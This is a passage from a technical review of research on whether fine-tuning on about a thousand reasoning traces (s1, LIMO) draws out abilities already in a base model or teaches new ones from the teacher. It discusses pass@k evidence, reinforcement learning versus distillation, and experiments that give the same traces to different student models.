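Up to 56% of the AIME 2025 gain could have required the teacher when it was QwQ-32B, compared with 40% when it was R1. QwQ-32B also did better than R1 in the comparison by Guha and colleagues, who measured QwQ-32B's own score on AIME 2025 at 62.7%. The student therefore roughly matched its teacher after fewer than a thousand examples. So little text can hardly have supplied most of the mathematics, and the same is true of the twenty traces that Du and colleagues used.

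The student trained on outputs from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning traces, scored below the base model on AIME 2024, so practice with the contest's questions and answer format can't explain the other students' gains. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's lack of flexible reasoning, but GPT-4o is also weaker at competition mathematics than R1 or QwQ-32B, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

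### Whose habits the student picked up

Hu and colleagues counted words in the models' answers to AIME 2024. The distilled student often wrote hesitant words such as "wait" and "maybe" and connectives such as "but" and "alternatively", in proportions that closely resembled R1's. DAPO and the base model hardly used "wait" or "alternatively". Reinforcement learning changed how often DAPO wrote some mathematical words but had little effect on how often it wrote words that were rare in the base model's answers.

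So the student got its style of reasoning from its teacher, as we would expect from distillation. But DAPO reached 50.6% on AIME 2024 without that style, so a model of this size evidently doesn't need to write out its reasoning as R1 does to solve many of these problems.

The team also had GPT-4o count how often each answer tried a different approach or questioned its own progress. The distilled student did both most often, and models with higher counts tended to score higher. However, the counts are per answer, and the student's answers are the longest. A 14,000-token answer has more room for these behaviors than a 1,100-token one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by zero-RL from a far larger base model, does write in the hesitant style. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger base models may already write this way before RL, or that DeepSeek's training was better.

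To test whether the words themselves matter, they stopped the student from writing 16 words and phrases, including "wait", "perhaps", "but" and "however".

| Test | Student | With banned words | Best zero-RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.2 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 52.9 | 38.0 | 33.3 |
| HMMT | 34.6 | 26.4 | 20.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0 | 56.0 | 57.7 |
| MATH500 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 90.7 |

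(The 52.9 comes from the paper's table for this test. If 50.0 is correct, the AIME 2025 loss is 12 points instead of 15.)

With words such as "but" and "however" banned, the student kept about three-quarters of its AIME 2024 gain, so it had learned more than to use those words. The ban didn't stop it from questioning its own work, though. In one printed example, it switched to Chinese to say that there might be a better method, and then again to say "but wait". The losses are therefore hard to interpret, because they could come from fewer checks or from having to write without the banned words, which would make anyone's reasoning clumsier. Banning equally common but neutral words would help separate these explanations.

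### Counting several attempts with pass@k

An average score hides the difference between a question that a model solves once in 50 attempts and one that it never solves. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, makes the difference visible. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a question and gets $c$ right, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

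The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the numerator counts those that contain only wrong ones. Suppose a model solves a question in 2 of 40 attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@8 is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{38}{8}}{\binom{40}{8}} = 1 - \frac{32 \times 31}{40 \times 39} \approx 36\%.$$

A simpler estimate, $1 - 0.95^8$, gives 34%. It tends to be slightly too low when $n$ is small, so researchers prefer the first formula.

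Hu and colleagues used 40 attempts per question to estimate pass@8:

| Test | Base | SimpleRL | ORZ | DAPO | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 46.9 | 48.7 | 65.9 | 71.3 | 82.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.9 | 28.1 | 53.4 | 51.7 | 74.7 |
| HMMT | 10.0 | 9.3 | 38.3 | 28.3 | 65.0 |

On AIME 2024, the base model rises from 16.8% with one attempt to 46.9% with eight, so many of its failures are on questions it can sometimes solve. SimpleRL looks like a nearly pure case of the reweighting that Li and Liu describe. It scores 10.5 points above the base model with one attempt, but almost the same with eight.

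The distilled student is different. It solves more with one attempt (61.2%) than the base model does with eight, and with eight attempts of its own it leads by 36 points. The comparison is somewhat hard on the base model, because eight of its answers total about 9,200 tokens, fewer than a single answer from the student. (But someone would have to pick out the correct answer among the base model's eight.)

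Eight attempts are also too few to detect that a model can solve a question it rarely gets right. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a pass@8 of 8%, but a pass@1024 of over 99.9%. The 36-point lead could come from questions that the base model solves occasionally or from ones it almost never solves.

### Up to 1,024 attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They measured pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts per question. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but as $k$ grew, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9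 points at $k = 128$.

DAPO-32B also began well ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and fell behind at large $k$. In Hu and colleagues' table, it leads the same base model by 24 points at eight attempts. A lead of that size can evidently disappear with more sampling, so the distilled student's lead at eight attempts doesn't prove that it gained a new ability.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. Over 450 training steps, its single-attempt score rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The trained model was more reliable on problems it could solve, but it solved about 43 fewer problems than the base model when each had 256 attempts.

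On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including only one that the base model did not solve.

They also compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from R1's answers, with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled model's curve stayed well above the base model's at every $k$, though they plot the results without printing values. They infer that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, gives a model reasoning patterns it didn't have. By Li and Liu's test, that would count as creation rather than elicitation.

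### Lucky guesses and rare successes

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Someone guessing uniformly at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would get the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, so this figure only illustrates the risk.

Yue and colleagues checked in two ways whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. They repeated the comparison between base models and reinforcement learning on coding problems, where a program must pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is unlikely to succeed, and found the same pattern. They also read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. For AIME 2024, they first removed questions that a model could sometimes answer without any working, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. One of the seven was unclear,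 and for five of the other six they found at least one response with correct reasoning.

But correctness is hard to judge even by hand. In one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct, the model calculates 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The method is sound, so the model wasn't purely guessing, but the solution is still incorrect.

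Lucky guesses cast more doubt on the claim that base models can already solve most of these problems than on the claim that distillation lets them solve more, because the base model had as many attempts as the student and still solved fewer problems.

A finite number of attempts can't show that a model is unable to solve a question. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,024 failed attempts, or 4.6% after 64. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) treats 64 attempts as enough for practical purposes and reports a similar limit on reinforcement learning, which it calls a coverage wall. Results also depend on the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no example solutions and cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, and a better prompt might let the models solve more questions.

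### Is it the teacher or the 800,000 examples?

The more serious objection is that DeepSeek's distilled models learned from about 800,000 examples, so the result may not hold for a student trained on a thousand.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate new knowledge from new ways of reasoning. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer each of the 7,500 MATH training questions 256 times and dropped the few it never solved. A much stronger QwQ model answered the rest, and they trained the small model on up to four correct traces per question, at most about 29,000 traces. Since the small model had already solved each of these questions at least once, they argue that the traces taught it reasoning patterns and no new knowledge.

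This student improved from 60% to 68% on MATH500. But as $k$ rose towards 256, its lead over the base model disappeared and the curves crossed. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which was trained on the 800,000 examples, kept its lead. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512 attempts.

The two students differed on the hardest questions. On MATH500, the base model solved 18 questions in only one to four of its 256 attempts. The student given reasoning-only training failed every attempt at seven of these, while DeepSeek's student failed every attempt at two. Kim and colleagues compare the reasoning-only result to the effect of reinforcement learning, which also raised accuracy on the easier questions but lowered it on the hardest.

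They conclude that distillation expands the set of problems a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge. If that is right, a student that learns only a procedure from its teacher should no longer outperform its base model at large $k$, as elicitation predicts.

The experiment leaves room for doubt, however. DeepSeek's student had a different teacher, almost 30 times as many examples and harder questions, so extra practice rather than new knowledge could explain its advantage. Even when a student can sometimes solve a question, the trace for it may contain a method the student doesn't know. The lead on AIME 2025 is only four questions, and uniform guessing would solve 23% of the questions with 256 attempts at each.

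It is also unclear which of the two students s1 resembles. Its training set is closer in size to the reasoning-only student's, but Muennighoff and colleagues removed the questions that the starting model solved, while Kim and colleagues removed those it didn't.

When Kim and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, its MATH500 score rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it on correct answers from a zero-RL version of itself raised the score to 74.2%, about level with the zero-RL model's 74.8%. The zero-RL model had no stronger teacher, and its answers were not noticeably longer or richer in words like "wait". So reinforcement learning can turn a model into a useful teacher for its own base, even when training the base on its own correct answers barely helps.

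### Later replies

Other studies also found that distillation widens coverage, but they too did not test fine-tuning on a thousand examples. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) reports that pass@k rose substantially after its distillation phase. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, sampled 256 answers per question and grouped similar ones. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct solutions, both correct and incorrect, while distillation increased the number of distinct correct ones. But they measured similarity by shared strings of characters, so two long answers that use the same method in different words could count as distinct. Their distilled models were DeepSeek's, trained on the same 800,000 examples.

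Two 2026 papers narrow the claim about reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to the training signal, since a question with no correct attempts provides nothing to reinforce, and argues that a curriculum can overcome it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that coverage can rise or fall. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, pass@1024 usually fell on mathematics tests. On BoxNet, a task that the Qwen3-14B base model rarely solved, pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0%.

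Cheng and colleagues show that such a rise doesn't require a new strategy. Suppose a model uses the only workable approach to a problem once in 10,000 attempts. It will find that approach in about 10% of sets of 1,024 attempts. If training makes the approach a hundred times as common, the model will find it in almost every set. Likewise, a distilled student that solves more questions at $k = 1024$ may have learned new methods from its teacher, or it may now use methods that were too rare in the base model to show up.

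### The missing test on s1 and LIMO

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a large-$k$ comparison of s1 or LIMO with their starting model. The closest substitute is the student model that Hu and colleagues trained on 920 examples and tested with eight attempts per problem.

Combining their figures with those of other studies gives a rough idea of what the test might find. On AIME 2024, the 920-example student's pass@8 of 82.7% corresponds to about 25 questions. The 7-billion-parameter base model that Yue and colleagues tested solved 23 with far more attempts, and a 32-billion-parameter one would presumably solve at least as many. The student's base model can therefore probably solve most of what the student solves in eight attempts, apart from some lucky guesses. The comparison is less clear on AIME 2025, where the student's pass@8 corresponds to about 22 questions and the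 1.5-billion-parameter base model that Kim and colleagues tested solved 17 in 256 attempts. The 32-billion-parameter base model might close that gap, but nobody has shown that it does.

The experiment wouldn't be difficult, since 1,024 attempts at all 30 AIME 2024 questions come to about 215 million tokens at s1's average of 6,984 tokens per answer. If the starting model caught up with s1, that would be strong evidence for elicitation. If it didn't, s1 would have learned something from the teacher's traces that the starting model can't produce in a thousand attempts, though that could still be a way of working rather than new mathematics.

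## The same traces given to different students

LIMO's hypothesis requires both good examples and a starting model that already has the relevant knowledge. Most experiments on small datasets vary the examples. To test the second requirement, experimenters have to give the same traces to different students.

### An older Qwen model and a range of sizes

Ye and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 800 traces as LIMO. The older model has the same architecture and size as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but Alibaba trained the newer one on better data, especially in mathematics and code. After training on the traces, the older model scored 9.2% on AIME 2024, compared with LIMO's 63.3%, and 65.2% on MATH500, compared with LIMO's 95.6%.

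They also trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on these traces. The AIME score rose from 2.5% at 3 billion parameters to 63.3% at 32 billion and 68.3% at 72 billion. The last increase amounts to only one and a half questions, and the 72-billion-parameter student did slightly worse than LIMO on MATH500.

Ye and colleagues conclude that richer pretrained knowledge lets a model make better use of a few examples. But they compare final scores, and the older model was surely weaker before fine-tuning. Comparing each model's gain over its own starting score would be fairer.

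LIMO gained 46.8 points on AIME, or 36.6 if we use the starting score that Muennighoff and colleagues measured. Ye and colleagues don't discuss the older model's starting score, but it can't have been below zero, so that model gained at most 9.2 points, less than LIMO with either starting score. On MATH500, LIMO gained 16.2 points, and the older model gained more if it started below 49%.

Gains in percentage points can also mislead, because a weak student's progress barely shows on a very hard test. LIMO's odds of a correct AIME answer rose from about 0.20 to 1.72, a factor of 8.7. The same factor would raise a student's accuracy from 1.1% to 9.2%. If the older model started at about 1%, which is plausible, the traces improved its odds by the same factor.

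Even a real difference in gains fits both explanations. A defender of elicitation would say that the older model lacked the mathematics for fine-tuning to bring out, while a defender of distillation would say that it couldn't follow the teachers' working well enough to learn from it. The two Qwen models also differ in their later training as chat assistants, not only in their pretraining.

### Small students and long traces

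Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested ten students from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used the 7,500 training questions of MATH and kept only those that both teachers in a comparison had answered correctly. For each student they measured two gaps:

$$\Delta_{\text{long}} = P_{\text{long}} - P_{\text{short}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{large}} = P_{\text{large}} - P_{\text{small}}.$$

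Each $P$ is the student's average score on five mathematics tests after training on one kind of trace. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the long traces and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the short ones. The large and small teachers were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, neither of which is a reasoning model. Li, Yue and colleagues call the negative values they found in small students the "small model learnability gap".

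| Student | Long | Short | Gap | Large teacher | Small teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |
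| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | 32.8 | 31.2 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | 25.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | 57.6 | 53.3 | +4.3 |

Every student with up to 3 billion parameters did worse with long traces than with short ones, and every larger student did better. The result for large teachers is weaker, because both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large teacher, and two other pairs of teachers, from the Gemma and Llama families, gave mixed results for small students.

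Mixing long and short traces helped. With one long trace for every four short ones, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9%, better than with either kind alone, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 35.1%. The mixture also shortened Qwen's answers to about 1,250 tokens, from nearly 3,400 with long traces only. So a small student can learn something from a reasoning model, but training only on long traces seems to leave it unable to end its answers.

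The paper gives no scores from before the fine-tune, so these gaps compare two kinds of training and don't show how much either one helped. Li, Yue and colleagues also varied the training method with model size, updating all the weights of the smaller students but using LoRA, with a learning rate ten times higher, for those above 14 billion parameters.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that s1 and LIMO fine-tuned, was both a student and the teacher for the short traces. Its "short" score therefore measures its performance after training on its own correct answers, which is the quantity $A(Q,B,B)$ that s1 and LIMO lack, though the paper doesn't emphasize this result. The model averaged 59.3% with its own traces, 59.5% with those of the 72-billion-parameter model, and 73.0% with QwQ-32B-Preview's. Using a larger ordinary teacher added almost nothing to the average, but using a reasoning model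 of the same size as the student added 13.7 points.

On AIME 2024, the same student scored 10.0% after training on its own traces and 40.0% after training on QwQ-32B-Preview's. Other groups measured 16.5% to 26.7% for the student before any fine-tuning, so training on its own traces probably didn't raise its score. The comparison is good evidence that the reasoning model's way of working mattered, as the intermediate view holds. But the student's own traces were short, so it doesn't show what the student could learn from long traces of its own.

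### Why small students get worse

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) did compare students with their own starting scores. They trained nine Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on between 8,000 and 220,000 correct DeepSeek-R1 traces, and averaged each model's scores on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500. After 8,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy. Even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%, then rose to 66% with 32,000 traces. The smallest students did not recover even with all 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B ended at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B at 15%, down from 24%.

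The students picked up the style very quickly. After 8,000 traces, the share of Qwen answers containing some reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. Luo and colleagues argue that the longer answers then gave the students more chances to go wrong. If each step fails with probability $\varepsilon$ and the student never notices, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

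If a student has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it has an 86% chance of getting all 15 steps of a solution right, but only a 37% chance for 100 steps. Long reasoning helps only if the student's checks catch more errors than the extra steps introduce.

To test this without requiring advanced mathematics, they gave the students arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30% after training on 8,000 traces, while its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter student calculated 11,250 + 50 as 11,290, repeated the mistake in three checks, and marked the result "Correct". It had solved the same problem in a few lines before the fine-tune.

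These students clearly knew how to add, so a low score after training on long traces doesn't show that a student lacked the knowledge. This makes the 2.5% that LIMO's smallest student scored on AIME weaker evidence that it lacked the knowledge to do better.

The training settings may explain some of the damage. Luo and colleagues used ten times LIMO's learning rate, and raised the number of examples per update from 8 to 32 as the dataset grew from 8,000 to 32,000 examples. Both runs made about 4,000 updates, but with fewer examples in each, the updates were much noisier for the smaller dataset. Steadier training may therefore explain part of the later recovery. LIMO's training run made about 190 updates with 64 examples each. In the revised LIMO paper, training on 400 traces raised the 32-billion-parameter student from 16.5% to 57.5% on AIME 2024.

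With enough data, small students can benefit from long traces. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports that training on OpenThoughts3, a much larger set of QwQ traces, substantially improved both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in mathematics and science. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by a wide margin for the 3-billion-parameter student, so the training method matters too.

Training on the traces can also help a student in ways its test score doesn't show. After training on 128,000 traces, Luo and colleagues' smallest Qwen student scored below its starting level, but reinforcement learning then raised its score to 13% above the baseline. The same reinforcement learning without the traces gave only minor gains. This supports the distillation explanation, since the student seems to have learned something useful from R1 that it lacked before, though it took over a hundred times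 as many traces as s1 used.

### Students outside the Qwen family

Llama-3.3-70B gained 3.8 points more from QwQ-32B-Preview's long traces than from short traces, compared with 13.7 for a Qwen student less than half its size, so size alone does not determine how much a student benefits. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) likewise found that Qwen students benefited more than Llama students from QwQ's data.

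One explanation is that Qwen models know more mathematics. A comparison of two 1.5-billion-parameter students by Li, Yue and colleagues offers some support for this. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba specialized in mathematics, had a much smaller disadvantage with long traces than the general version. This is a better control than comparing models of different sizes. But the mathematics model has probably also seen more worked solutions, so it may have had more practice at reasoning as well as more knowledge. Another possible explanation is that QwQ's style suits other Qwen models.

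Llama students can still gain a lot. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on traces from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Training on questions and answers without traces gave 3.43%. On MATH, it rose from 1.01% to between 12% and 16% with traces, but training without them gave 11.25%.

The raw model scored below 1% on GSM8K's school-level problems, which probably means it wasn't answering in the expected form. The teachers' traces may have taught it to work step by step and then state an answer, which are modest skills that s1's starting model already had. The large gain may therefore not be the effect on a weak student that distillation predicts, and comparing it with other gains is only fair if the starting scores reflect what the models can do.

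None of these studies repeats s1 or LIMO on another model family using a thousand long traces and a strong starting model of similar size, with scores from before and after fine-tuning. As of October 2026, no such replication appears to exist for OLMo, whose training data is public.

### Equal knowledge, different exposure

A better test would fine-tune two students on the same thousand traces. Both would know the same mathematics, but only one would have seen long reasoning traces in pretraining. If fine-tuning brings out habits a model already has, that student should gain much more. If students learn the habits from the teacher's traces, the other student should gain at least as much, since it has more to learn.

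*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) controlled pretraining and gave the same fine-tune to game-puzzle models of 20 to 680 million parameters. Among models of the same size, those with stronger pretraining scored higher afterwards, so the starting model matters for reasons other than size. For the larger models, training on reasoning traces gave the best pass@16, especially on harder puzzles, while training on the winning moves alone added little to it. The traces evidently widened the range of solutions these models could find, which fits distillation better than simple reweighting. However, the study varied the strength of pretraining without matching students on knowledge.

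Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, came closest to the test described above. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One model got no special reasoning data, and the other three drew a fifth of their training data from different reasoning datasets. They then trained all four on the same long traces, from the collection that Guha and colleagues built.

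| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average before | Maths before | Average after | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 47.2 | 29.9 | 42.8 |
| Long traces | 55.0 | 52.6 | 37.3 | 50.5 |
| Broad, mixed quality | 64.1 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 60.8 |
| Broad, plus long traces | 64.1 | 72.4 | 51.0 | 64.7 |

(The later tests were harder and included AIME, so the lower numbers don't mean that the models got worse.)

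The last two models had the same average score before the fine-tune, but the one that had also been trained on long traces finished 4.3 points ahead. In mathematics it started three points behind and finished four ahead. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect of pretraining that fine-tuning unlocks. It shows that two models with the same average score on ordinary tests can respond differently to the same traces, as elicitation predicts.

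The result is limited as evidence about s1. The fine-tune used 4.8 million samples, compared with s1's thousand. The long traces in pretraining came from the same collection as the fine-tuning data, so the better student may have gained from seeing similar examples twice. With one pretraining run per model, a four-point difference could partly be luck.

Claims that s1 and LIMO revealed a latent ability are hard to verify because Alibaba hasn't published Qwen2.5's training data, and Ye and colleagues describe it only in general terms. Qwen2.5 came out before DeepSeek-R1, so it can't have trained on R1's traces, but it could have trained on reasoning written by earlier models. If it did, some of the ability that the fine-tunes elicited came from distilling those models.

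Some developers now openly include such exposure in their training recipes. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) notes that Olmo 3's recipe includes thinking traces in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano was trained on fine-tuning-style examples during pretraining. With an open recipe like Olmo 3's, researchers could train a second version without the traces, check that the two versions have similar mathematical knowledge, and fine-tune both on s1K.
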